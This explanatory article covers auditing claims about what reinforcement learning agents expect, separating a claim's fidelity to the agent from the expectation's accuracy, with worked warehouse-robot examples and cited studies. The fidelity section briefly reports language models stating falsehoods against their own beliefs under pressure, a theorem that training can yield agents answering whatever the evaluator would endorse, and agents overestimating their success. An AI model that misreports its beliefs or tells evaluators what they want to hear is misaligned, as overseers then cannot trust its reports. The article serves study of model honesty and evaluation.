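# How to check claims about what a reinforcement learning agent expects

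## What an agent's expectation is and what it can be checked against

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving rewards. The agent acts on an environment, which may be a board game, a web shop or a warehouse. Each reward is a number, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total. Agents trained this way can play games better than people do and control complex physical systems, but the training does not produce an explanation of their behaviour, so people and tools supply one. An engineer might say that a robot "thinks it will make it", or an agent built on a language model might write that it is 90% sure of success. Both are claims about what an agent expects, and either may be false even if the agent succeeds.

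### The basic vocabulary

A state is the situation of the environment at one moment. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Outside simple games, most agents have to act on only part of the state, since a camera, for example, doesn't show what is behind a shelf. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

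Agents learn to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually counted for less. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write the return from step t in the standard way:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + γ² R(t+3) + …

Here R stands for the rewards, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. For example, an invented warehouse robot loses 1 point for every step on the way to the loading dock and receives 10 points for the step that reaches it. The discount factor is 0.9, so if the next three rewards are −1, −1 and 10, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

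Suppose now that a forklift delays the robot by one step in half of all runs from this state. The rewards in those runs are −1, −1, −1 and 10, for a return of 4.58. The true value of the state is the average return the policy would get from it over unlimited repetitions, which here is 5.39. The value estimate is the agent's prediction of that average. If the robot's network outputs 6, the estimate is too high by 0.61, though it would seem slightly too low to someone who had seen only one undisturbed run, with its return of 6.2.

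Both quantities can also be defined for actions. An action value is the average return if the agent takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards. Comparing a left turn with a right turn requires an action value for each.

### The forms an expectation can take

An agent's expectation here means what the agent predicts will happen, however it represents that prediction. The value estimate is the most familiar form, but it covers only reward.

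A general value function applies the same mathematics to a signal other than reward. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) gives the example of a system that predicts whether there is an obstacle to its left or right. Such a prediction needs a signal, a policy that the system is assumed to follow, and a discount factor that sets how far ahead the prediction reaches. In the paper's robotic arm data, a discount factor of 0.99 corresponded to roughly 2.5 seconds of movement. A general value function can also represent a probability. For example, the signal could be 1 on the step when the warehouse robot reaches the dock and 0 on every other step, with a discount factor of 1 and a limit of 60 steps. The signal then adds up to 1 over a run if the robot arrives in time and 0 if it does not, so the average total over runs is the probability of arriving in time. The robot's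 ordinary value estimate is in points of reward and is not a probability of this kind, and it does not determine which events the robot expects.

Some agents search through possible sequences of actions before they move. The plan they choose lists the states they should pass through, which makes the expectation fairly explicit. The search needs a model of the environment. If nobody has written one by hand, it may be a learned world model, a neural network trained to predict how the environment responds to actions. A world model also predicts the results of actions the agent never takes. The world model doesn't have to be a separate component of the agent. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that acts optimally under every shift in its environment must have learned the causal workings of that environment, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl,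 Ward and colleagues, 2026) builds on their theorem. In such an agent, the prediction may exist only as a hidden representation, a pattern of activity inside the network that doesn't appear in any output.

The last form is a probability stated in words. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a language-model agent wrote a number from 0 to 100 at each step to give the probability that the current episode would end in success. The target for this number is P(Y = 1 | h), where Y is 1 if the agent solves the task and h is everything it has seen and done so far.

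An agent can hold several of these forms of expectation at once, and they may disagree. Hathidara found that before the stated number was trained, a by-product of the agent's text predicted success better than the stated number did in all three test environments. This by-product was how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words. After training, the stated number was the better predictor. An agent may therefore not have a single expectation, and a claim that fits one form may be wrong about another.

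### Two questions: fidelity and accuracy

The invented robot is now at a junction where two aisles lead to the dock. One claim about the robot is that it expects to reach the dock within 60 steps with probability 0.8 if it turns left and 0.6 if it turns right. The claim could come from an engineer, an explanation tool, a probe that reads the network's activity, or the robot itself.

The claim is a statement about the robot's expectation, which is something in the robot. What happens is how often the robot would arrive in time after each turn, which depends on both the robot and the warehouse. An audit has to check whether the claim matches the expectation, which is its fidelity, and whether the expectation matches what happens, which is its accuracy. Either, both or neither can hold, as these invented figures for the left turn show.

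| Claim | Robot's expectation | Share of runs that arrive in time | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | holds | holds |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | holds | fails |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | fails | holds |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | fails | fails |

The second row correctly describes an overconfident robot. In the third row, the robot judges its chances well, but the speaker misreports what it expects. The error in the fourth row is easy to miss because the number in the claim matches the robot's actual chances, but the robot expects something else.

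A rollout is one run of the agent from a chosen state to the end of the episode or to a fixed horizon. A large batch of rollouts after a left turn would measure the third column. The result would be about 0.8 in both the first and last rows, so an auditor with only rollouts could not tell a faithful claim from a false one. Rollouts can be used to check whether a known expectation is accurate, but they are not enough to determine what the agent expects.

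Research on the honesty of language models makes nearly the same division. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model states, what it believes and what is true. It takes a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, then puts the model under pressure to state something false. Across 27 models, the match between belief and truth tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the match between statement and belief tended to fall (−0.60). These figures do not carry over to robots, because the questions concerned established facts rather than the outcome of an episode. They do show that the two matches are separate quantities, and that a good score on one is no evidence of a good score on the other. Fidelity is broader than honesty, which concerns only what a system says for itself, because an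 engineer's sincere mistake about a robot is also a failure of fidelity.

A record of true statements is weak evidence that an agent's answers match its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an agent above a certain level of capability is honest exactly when its answers are true. If its best guesses are always right, checking its answers against the world would seem to check them against its beliefs as well. But the theorem doesn't show that training produces an honest agent. The same paper proves that rewarding correct answers may instead produce an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would endorse, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. This agent and an honest one answer differently only on questions the evaluator gets wrong, and an auditor has no answer key for those.

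The same gap appears in experiments with acting agents. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three models attempted 100 programming tasks and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated how likely each finished solution was to be correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of tasks; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%. The reviewers clearly overestimated success, but the results don't show whether the GPT-5.2-Codex agent that wrote the code expected 73%, because a reviewer with different instructions gave that estimate. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, even though the model and the finished code were unchanged.

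Hathidara had the acting agent itself state its probability of success and trained that number against results. The reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated probability and Y is the result, and on average it is largest when c equals the true chance of success. On household tasks in a text environment, the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. But the reward depends only on the stated number and the result, so it gives no direct incentive for the number to match whatever steers the agent's actions. *Why2Speak* (2026) notes a similar limit for stated reasons. Reinforcement learning raised the agreement between a policy's stated reasons and the correct ones from 0.378 to as much as 0.474, but such agreement does not establish that a stated reason reflects the computation behind the decision.

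A prediction can score well on accuracy even when it is hardly a forecast. In 2019 Kearney and Pilarski compared two predictions of the elbow angle of a robotic arm. One rose before the angle did, but the other, which changed only after the angle had changed, had the lower error. In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) reproduced the effect with a simulated agent that was supposed to predict whether it could touch a wall, and observed that a collision signal is useless for making decisions if it arrives after the collision. The problem also occurs with newer agents. In Hathidara's recorded household episodes, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output separated successes from failures better than the trained confidence did (0.787 against 0.681, on a scale where 0.5 is chance).

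Sometimes we cannot yet answer the fidelity question. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty is operationally undefined where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. The same problem arises with a robot when nobody has located its expectation. We can still count its arrivals, but the count does not determine whether a claim about its expectation is true.

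### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that builds tools for making reinforcement learning agents understandable. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work in the field often left unclear what it was explaining. They separate three targets: behaviour (how the agent acts), outcomes (the measurable consequences, such as the expected return) and predictions (estimates of those outcomes). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) found that only 55 of 238 papers in the field compare their method with another one as an explanation.

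The paper's first example is a vehicle that follows road signs and turns right at a junction. Turning left would reach the destination by a route of the same length, so the expected return is 8 either way. The sign explains the vehicle's behaviour but doesn't affect the outcome. In the second example, an agent plays tic-tac-toe perfectly against a perfect opponent and must block a line immediately or lose. The opponent's two marks matter greatly to the outcome, because without them the agent would not know where to block. But they contribute nothing to the predicted return, which is zero in every state because every game ends in a draw. An onlooker who inferred from the block that the agent expected to lose would be wrong.

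The warehouse claim is about a prediction. Turning left is behaviour, and it would fit expectations of 0.8 and 0.6 as well as 0.3 and 0.2. How often the robot arrives is an outcome. Beechey and colleagues allow the prediction to come from an outside observer, who may use information that the agent does not use, and Beechey and Şimşek (2025) keep that definition in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. Their purpose is to measure how much each input contributes to an estimate, so it does not matter whose estimate it is. In an audit it does matter, because a tool can forecast the robot's arrivals very well even if the robot's own expectation is different.

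### What each kind of check requires

The facts available to an auditor depend on access, and the tools below are ordered from least to most demanding. Logs record what the agent observed, did and received, and they may be all an auditor has for a robot already working in a real warehouse. A simulator stands in for the environment, so an auditor with a copy of the agent can run that copy without touching the real warehouse. A reset returns the environment to a starting state, which requires control over the environment. A rollout from that state also requires permission to let the agent act there, usually many times. A restore returns both the environment and the agent to a particular earlier moment of an episode, including the agent's memory and everything in the environment that affects what happens next. A counterfactual replay requires a restore and a way to change only one thing before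 the agent continues.

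## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Nobody can test the claim "the robot thinks it will make it" as written, because it doesn't specify what counts as making it, how long the robot has, or which version of its network controls it. Before collecting any data, an auditor has to specify the situation, the policy, the first action, the event, the time limit, and who or what decides whether the event happened. Kearney and Pilarski call the settings that determine what a prediction is about its question parameters. They distinguish these from answer parameters, such as the learning rate, which affect only how the agent learns the prediction. Two predictions with different question parameters can have different values and both be correct.

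### What to fix, and in what order

The situation can be the full state of the environment or the history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. The choice matters when something is out of sight. Suppose a hidden forklift blocks the left aisle in one of every six runs in which the warehouse robot has the same history. If the robot turns left, it arrives in time in 30% of the runs with the forklift and 90% of the others. Its chance of arriving in time is then 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.8 given the history, but either 0.3 or 0.9 given the full state. The robot can do no better than expect 0.8 from what it has seen, but an auditor who restores a moment with the forklift in place and has the robot turn left from there many times will get about 0.3. A claim about what an agent expects should therefore usually specify the history as the situation.

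A language-model agent's estimate of success also depends on what information it has. Kaddour and colleagues ask agents to estimate the probability of success given the information available at the time of asking. On one programming task, an agent that had seen only the task and the existing code estimated a 45% chance of success. A reviewing agent that had also seen the finished code estimated 82%, and the code failed. The two estimates rest on different information, so the gap doesn't show that either agent was inconsistent.

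Next, the auditor should specify the policy, by naming a saved version of the network and its settings, and then the first action. If the robot always turns left at this junction, its ordinary runs don't show what happens after a right turn. The auditor has to force a right turn once and let the policy choose every action after it.

People often don't say which event they mean, especially when they call an agent "confident". A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and many such models give a probability for each possible movement. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step task in which the policy gives its second action a probability of only 0.5, yet the probability of success is 1 because either choice succeeds. This can happen in practice when a robot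 arm moves without holding anything, since it makes no difference whether the gripper is open or closed.

The time limit and the judge can change the result even if the robot does the same thing. In the simulated tasks that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use, an episode ends as soon as the robot completes the task. In their recordings of one real robot arm, every run lasts 50 steps, and the arm keeps moving after it succeeds. Suppose the arm puts an object in place at step 30 and knocks it off at step 45. The run is a success if the object only has to be in place at some point, but a failure if it has to be in place at the end.

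With all of this fixed, the quantity has the form

P(event within L steps | state, action, policy)

where the bar means "given", L is the time limit, and the history replaces the state if the agent sees only part of its environment. For the invented robot, the entries could be as follows.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| History | Everything the robot has observed up to the junction |
| Policy | Saved network version 12, with no random exploration |
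| First action | Left turn |
| Event | The whole robot is inside the marked loading bay |
| Time limit | 60 steps, counting the turn as step 1 |
| Judge | A sensor in the bay, not the robot's own status message |

The loose claim is now two statements: the robot expects this probability to be 0.8, and it expects the same probability with a right turn to be 0.6.

### Why a value estimate is not a probability

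A discounted sum can be mistaken for a probability. Suppose a general value function adds up a signal that is 1 on every step the robot spends in the bay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total can reach 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the signal is 1 only on the step of arrival, the total can't exceed 1, but it still isn't the chance of arriving. If the robot is certain to arrive on step 20, the total is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14.

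Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, describe discounting as a random ending. A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance after every step that the counting stops. The 0.14 is therefore the probability that the robot arrives before the counting stops, not the probability that it arrives at all. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that a true value is the probability of success when, as with the earlier arrival signal, the total is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting.

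The warehouse robot's ordinary value estimate meets neither condition. With its usual rewards and discount factor, being certain to arrive on step n is worth −10 + 20 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is −9.89 for step 50 and −9.99 for step 70. Even an excellent value estimate would therefore barely distinguish meeting the 60-step limit from missing it by ten steps.

### Mismatches that look like the agent's errors

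Discounting is one of several reasons why an agent's estimate can differ from an auditor's measurement without being wrong. The agent may also have learned from different rewards than the auditor uses. Training programs often clip rewards, limiting every value to a range such as −1 to 1. If the program clips the robot's 10 points to 1, arriving in three steps is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −1.09 instead of 6.2. That estimate would seem far too low to an auditor who uses the original rewards. Engineers also shape rewards, for example by adding a small bonus for every metre towards the dock, and then the estimate will seem too high.

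Many agents also take occasional random actions during training to explore. If the robot does so on 1% of steps, 45% of its 60-step runs contain at least one random action. Some learning methods estimate the value of the policy with these actions included, and others estimate it without them. An auditor who switches exploration off for the test has to know which kind of estimate the robot has learned.

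The policy may also have changed since the agent made its prediction. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that in a typical run of DQN, a standard agent for Atari games, a single training update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that such a change would take 1,000 updates. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states, so a stable score is not evidence that the policy is stable. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) extends the finding to value estimates, which also change in states that were not part of the update.

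An auditor can remove these mismatches by using the training rewards and discount factor, matching the exploration setting, and taking the prediction and the rollouts from the same saved network. Any remaining difference beyond chance variation is the agent's error.

### A low error can reward the wrong predictor

The size of that error depends on how the auditor measures it. In the earlier example of the robotic arm, the predictor that lagged behind had the lower error. Kearney and colleagues explain why in the 2022 journal version of their paper, using a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back. The target is the discounted sum of the signal with a discount factor of 0.3, so it depends almost entirely on the next few steps. One predictor repeats the last signal it received, so it is wrong only around the jump and the drop, which are the only moments when a forecast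 would be useful. The other predictor rises and falls ahead of the signal but doesn't match the target exactly, and its small errors add up to a larger total. A perfect forecast would have no error, so the measure misleads only when it compares imperfect predictors, but nearly all comparisons in practice are of that kind.

They then tested this in Minecraft. A simulated agent moved around a 30-by-30-block pen, seeing 100 randomly chosen pixels of its camera image and sensing whether it was touching a wall. It had to predict whether it would feel a wall if it reached out. One predictor used the pixels. The other had a single constant input, so it could not distinguish one place from another and could only adjust its output after a touch. Because the agent was not reaching out all the time, the researchers could not compare the predictions with observed returns. They instead used RUPEE, which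 estimates how far a predictor still is from the best it can do with its own inputs. Over 250,000 steps, averaged over 30 trials, the predictor with the constant input accumulated less error by this measure, because it had little left to learn even though its best possible predictions were poor.

The problem appeared when other predictions depended on this one. The agent also learned to predict whether it could touch a wall after turning left or right, using the touch prediction as the target. These forecasts had only slightly higher error when built on the constant-input predictor than with the alternative. But when the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, its forecast for the left side wrongly indicated a wall there.

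Kearney and colleagues propose examining how a predictor learns as well as its error. Their method gives every input its own step size, which controls how quickly that input's weight changes. The step size shrinks as the weight settles. They divide the size of each weight by its step size and average the results. A high average means that the predictor relies on inputs whose weights are large and stable. Late in training, this measure separated the two touch predictors because the weight on the constant input stayed small. Step sizes alone did not separate them. The method requires access to the weights of a predictor that is still learning, and they tested it only on simple linear predictors in one simulated room. An auditor without that access can still exclude predictors that merely repeat the last signal, by scoring collision forecasts only at moments before contact.

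*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) supports the argument that total error is a poor guide. It uses a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal while irrelevant objects move about. Two learned world models differed by only 1% in total prediction error, but an agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes when it planned with one and in 37% when it planned with the other. The worse model made more of its errors on things that mattered, such as the positions of the agent and the key. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant parts of the state. The researchers knew which parts were relevant because they had designed the world, and their attempt to estimate relevance from a learned model did not work well. A testable claim partly avoids this difficulty because it names the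 event on which to measure the error.

### Brier score, calibration error and AUROC

When the event either happens or does not, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (f − Y)², where f is the forecast and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Three invented forecasters show how the measures can give conflicting results on the same four runs of the robot.

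| Forecaster | Forecasts for the two runs that arrive | Forecasts for the two runs that are late | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.344 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.75 |

Forecaster B ranks every run correctly but has the worst Brier score, because its average forecast is 0.875 and only half the runs arrive. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, since half the runs it forecasts at 50% arrive, but its forecasts don't distinguish the runs that arrive from those that don't. Forecaster C ranks three of the four pairs correctly and has the best Brier score.

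Francis-Meretzki and colleagues split the Brier score into two parts to separate these qualities. If η is the share of runs with forecast f that succeed, the score is the average of (f − η)² plus the average of η(1 − η). The first part measures miscalibration, and the second is small if the forecasts sort runs into groups that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. The expected calibration error is a common alternative to the first part. It groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between forecast and success rate across the groups. If B's four forecasts are put in one group, its expected calibration error is 0.375.

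A large improvement in the Brier score may mean only that the agent has learned how rare success is. Hathidara's training lowered the score on household tasks from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful episodes, and always forecasting a 5.7% chance of success would have scored 0.054 on those steps.

### Four ways to compare successes with failures

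AUROC avoids this problem because a constant forecast always scores 0.5, but it is harder to interpret when an agent gives a forecast at every step. Hathidara points out that a step can rank correctly because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because of how far the episode has run. Failed attempts tend to differ in length from successful ones, so the step number alone helps predict the result.

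In the recorded household episodes described earlier, step number and output length alone predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence. They also did better in text adventures, with an AUROC of 0.855 against 0.722, but in web shopping the confidence did better, with 0.850 against 0.799. The confidence still carried some information of its own. After Hathidara removed what step number and length could explain, it scored 0.626 for household tasks, 0.677 for text adventures and 0.811 for web shopping, while the untrained agent's confidence fell to about chance.

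Hathidara then ran live household agents several times on each task and calculated AUROC in four ways, which differ only in the steps they compare. The results below are for the untrained agent and for one of the four trained versions.

| Comparison | What it compares | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a success with any step of a failure | 0.689 | 0.761 |
| Between tasks | The same steps, each given its task's average confidence | 0.825 | 0.862 |
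| Within a task | Successes and failures at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585 |
| Within a task at equal depth | The same task at the same step number | 0.633 | 0.659 |

The figures for equal depth cover whole episodes, while the others cover only the first three steps, where the step number alone is no better than chance. Of the four changes, only the pooled one was clearly different from zero. None of the trained versions became clearly better than the untrained agent at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same household task. They mainly learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail. The within-task figures are also uncertain, because few tasks had both a success and a failure. In text adventures, the within-task score rose by 0.070 over the first three steps, but a control run did not establish that the calibration reward caused this.

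In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) used similar matching to train a simulated robot arm. Each training pair matched a moment in a successful episode with a moment about the same fraction of the way through a failed episode of the same task. Training raised the probabilities of the chosen movements in the success relative to those in the failure. AUROC on new episodes rose from 0.449 to 0.733. The matching was imperfect, since the halfway points of a short success and a long failure may be different stages of the task. Training also changed the policy, and average task success fell from 58% to 55%, so an auditor who trains an agent to report its expectations may end up testing a different agent.

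For the warehouse robot, a pooled score could be high just because the robot has learned that distant docks are harder to reach. That score would provide little evidence about the junction, where both turns have the same dock and starting point. Evidence about left and right has to come from runs that start at the same junction with the same history.

### Choosing between level, ranking and calibration

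Finally, the auditor must decide which property of the expectation to test. One option is its level, meaning its numerical value, such as 0.8 for a left turn at this junction. Testing whether the level is accurate takes repeated runs from the same situation, and a later section covers how many are needed. The result supports a claim about that particular situation, which a warehouse manager needs when deciding whether to hold a lorry for the robot.

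Ranking is enough for choosing which turn to take or which runs a person should watch, but it doesn't show whether the numbers are right. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, telling the GPT-based reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 0.11 for correct solutions and 0.12 for faulty ones. The reviewer became no better at telling the two apart, and a simple mathematical correction of the original estimates reduced the calibration error much further, to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the instruction.

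Calibration is a property of the agent's forecasts as a group. Testing it takes only one result for each forecast, so an auditor with enough forecasts can do it without resetting the environment. But calibration cannot support a claim about a single junction. If the robot expects 0.8 at two equally common junctions where its real chances are 1.0 and 0.6, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated even though both are wrong.

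## Finding the expectation in the agent's outputs and internal state

An auditor who wants to find out what an agent expects can start with its value estimate, because many agents already compute one and use it to choose actions. But the estimate condenses everything the agent expects into one number, and very different futures can produce the same number.

### Why one value can fit two futures

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, describe an agent that starts in state s0, where going up leads to state s1 and going down leads to state s2, with no reward either way. Its next move ends the episode. From s1 it earns 2 points for going up and 1 for going down, and from s2 it earns 1 for going up and 2 for going down. Without discounting, the best route through either state is worth 2, so an auditor who finds a value of 2 at s0 can't tell whether the agent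 expects to visit s1 or s2.

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), Yau and colleagues conclude that nobody can recover an agent's expected future from its values after training if several policies are equally good. The published NeurIPS reviews include the objection that one counterexample shows only that no method works in every case. An auditor who has the values for every state could, for example, follow the highest value from one state to the next. But the auditor would need to know where each action leads. Taking that from the real environment produces a simulated future, which may differ from what the agent expects if it learned from unusual experience.

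### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues instead record the expected future while the agent is learning. They start from Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of action values, Q(s, a). After every step, Q-learning moves one entry towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action with the highest value there, and α sets how far the entry moves. The belief map, H, changes at the same moment and by the same rule:

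H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Each H(s, a) is a table with one number for every combination of state and action. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current combination and 0 everywhere else, so H adds up visits in the same way that Q adds up rewards. In the small example, the finished map for going up from s0 has a 1 at s1 and a 0 at s2, and the map for going down has a 0 at s1 and a 1 at s2. Belief maps closely resemble the successor representation, an older idea that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a general value function whose signal marks visits to a state.

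If both tables start at zero, multiplying each entry in the map by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly Q(s, a) throughout training. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent goes up from s1 for the first time, earning 2 points. The value of that move rises from 0 to 1 and its entry in the map rises from 0 to 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1. After the second time, they are 1.5 and 0.75, and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action, so for blackjack Yau and colleagues had to add states for winning, losing, drawing and going bust.

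This agreement does not prove that a map is right. At s0, a map that goes through s1 and one that goes through s2 both give a value of 2, so a wrong map could pass the same check. A better reason to trust the map is that it comes from the same experience as the values, weighted in the same way. A tabular agent could discard its values, recalculate them from the map whenever it needed them, and act exactly as before.

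The guarantee doesn't extend to agents that use neural networks. These networks start with random weights, so the map and the values disagree before training begins, and the proof fails at its first step. The map also has a separate network, which is trained to reduce the map's own error. Yau and colleagues found the resulting maps useful, but they warn that a wrong map could lead people to blame an agent for an intention it didn't have. The size of the maps is another obstacle. In their taxi task, which has 500 states and 6 actions, the table of values has 3,000 entries and a full set of belief maps has 9 million.

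### When the map differs from the simulated future

A belief map is most useful when the agent expects something that would not happen. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded experience, then compared each agent's map with forward simulations of the actual game. In a hand where the player's cards add up to 7 and the dealer shows a 5, the badly trained agent's map gave too much weight to going bust after taking another card. This explains why the agent stopped drawing cards too early. The simulation could not reveal the mistaken expectation because it used the real odds.

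One NeurIPS reviewer replied that this showed only that researchers can engineer such a mismatch, not that it matters in realistic cases. The reviewer saw little reason to prefer a belief map when there is no mismatch, since a simulation is easy to run. Yau and colleagues also report a mismatch that nobody engineered. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the simulation followed the same path every time, but the map spread over many paths. They attribute this to the agent's coarse view of the cart's position and speed. That makes the agent uncertain rather than mistaken, like the warehouse robot that can't see a hidden forklift, so the case doesn't answer the objection.

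It is also unclear whether a map that the agent never uses is the agent's belief. With tables there is a good case that it is, because the map contains everything needed to calculate the values that determine the agent's actions. With neural networks, the map could just be a good forecast by a second network that learned from the same experience. Another NeurIPS reviewer suggested building an agent whose intention is known in advance, or using the map to change what an agent does. Either would be stronger evidence than a map that looks plausible.

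Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate predictor for each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous staircase. They describe these predictors as "outside the black box". Their tool can produce explanations in the agent's voice, for example that it fears falling down the stairs if it goes up. But while a belief map follows the action the agent prefers, the staircase predictor's output is based on the agent always taking the action most likely to lead to the stairs, so a high output means that the stairs are within easy reach, not that the agent expects to fall down them.

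### Predicting each reward separately

Few works explain an agent's action by what the agent expects to happen. Saulières counted 31, fewer than for any other way of explaining actions. Of these, 16 describe future states, as belief maps do, and 10 describe rewards.

Temporal reward decomposition belongs to the second group and separates the rewards by when they arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down is worth 3.52. These totals are similar, but separating the rewards shows very different expectations: 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for going up, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for going down.

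Towers and colleagues' method replaces the network's single output for each action with N + 1 outputs. The first N predict the next N rewards, and the last predicts the total of all later rewards. Training moves each prediction towards a discounted prediction made one step later. For example, the prediction for five steps ahead moves towards the next step's prediction for four steps ahead. When they trained only the sum of the outputs, the individual outputs did not converge to the right rewards.

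To choose an action, the agent adds up the outputs for each action and takes the one with the highest total, so the separate predictions are part of how it decides. This is an important advantage over a belief map with its own network, but an existing agent has to be retrained. Towers and colleagues retrained agents for three Atari games, and training ran about 10% slower. The new agents scored about as well as the originals and had similar action values. But the auditor learns what the new agent expects, and the original may have expected the rewards at other times.

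In Space Invaders, an agent with N = 40 expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps. It was confident about rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead, but its prediction for the fourth reward was spread over steps 30 to 40. Each reward here is either 0 or 1, so the expected reward equals the probability of receiving a 1. This doesn't hold for the warehouse robot. Suppose again that a forklift delays the robot by one step in half of all runs. Perfect predictions would then be as follows.

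| Step | Average reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.645 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.645 |

The last column adds up to 5.39, the true value from the earlier example, and it shows when the robot expects to be rewarded. But on step 3 the robot either gains 10 points or loses 1, and the table shows only the average, 4.5. A robot that always received 4.5 points and then 5 would have the same table. The averages also don't show which aisle the robot expects to take, or whether it expects a collision that carries no penalty.

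*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that predicts events as well as rewards. For each future step up to a limit, it estimates the probability that an event happens on that step after a given first action. The warehouse robot can arrive only once per run, so adding the probabilities for steps 1 to 60 would give exactly the quantity in the claim. The method can also learn these probabilities for a right turn when the policy prefers left. However, it learns them separately from the value function that the agent uses for its decisions, so the forecast may not be the agent's own. Ruggeri and colleagues place belief maps in the same family of methods.

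If an agent searches ahead, as the game-playing system MuZero does, an auditor can read its plan without an extra predictor. Researchers have also found plans in the internal activity of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### Forecasts that a language model writes

Agents built on language models can write out their forecasts, so an auditor can read them without access to the neural network. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measured the accuracy of forecasts that a model wrote in its reasoning while working in a computer terminal. Of the explicit predictions, 69.9% were correct before the model was trained to predict its environment, and 78.3% were correct afterward. These figures don't show whether the model acted on what it wrote.

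Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. A language model forecast what it would see after each possible action, then rated the actions with those forecasts in view. Across three models and 1,590 decisions, showing a model the true results increased its share of best choices by 8 to 11 percentage points compared with showing it no forecasts. Showing it its own forecasts changed that share by at most 1.2 points. The forecasts did affect the models' choices, since giving them forecasts for other actions made those choices worse.

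Forecasts raised one model's success rate over whole episodes from 81.3% to 90.3%, although only 32% of the target objects it imagined were there. Reminding the model of what it had already seen in each place produced two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the forecasts restate what the model already believes about each action. If they are right, a forecast can be faithful to the model's beliefs even though it is usually wrong about the environment.

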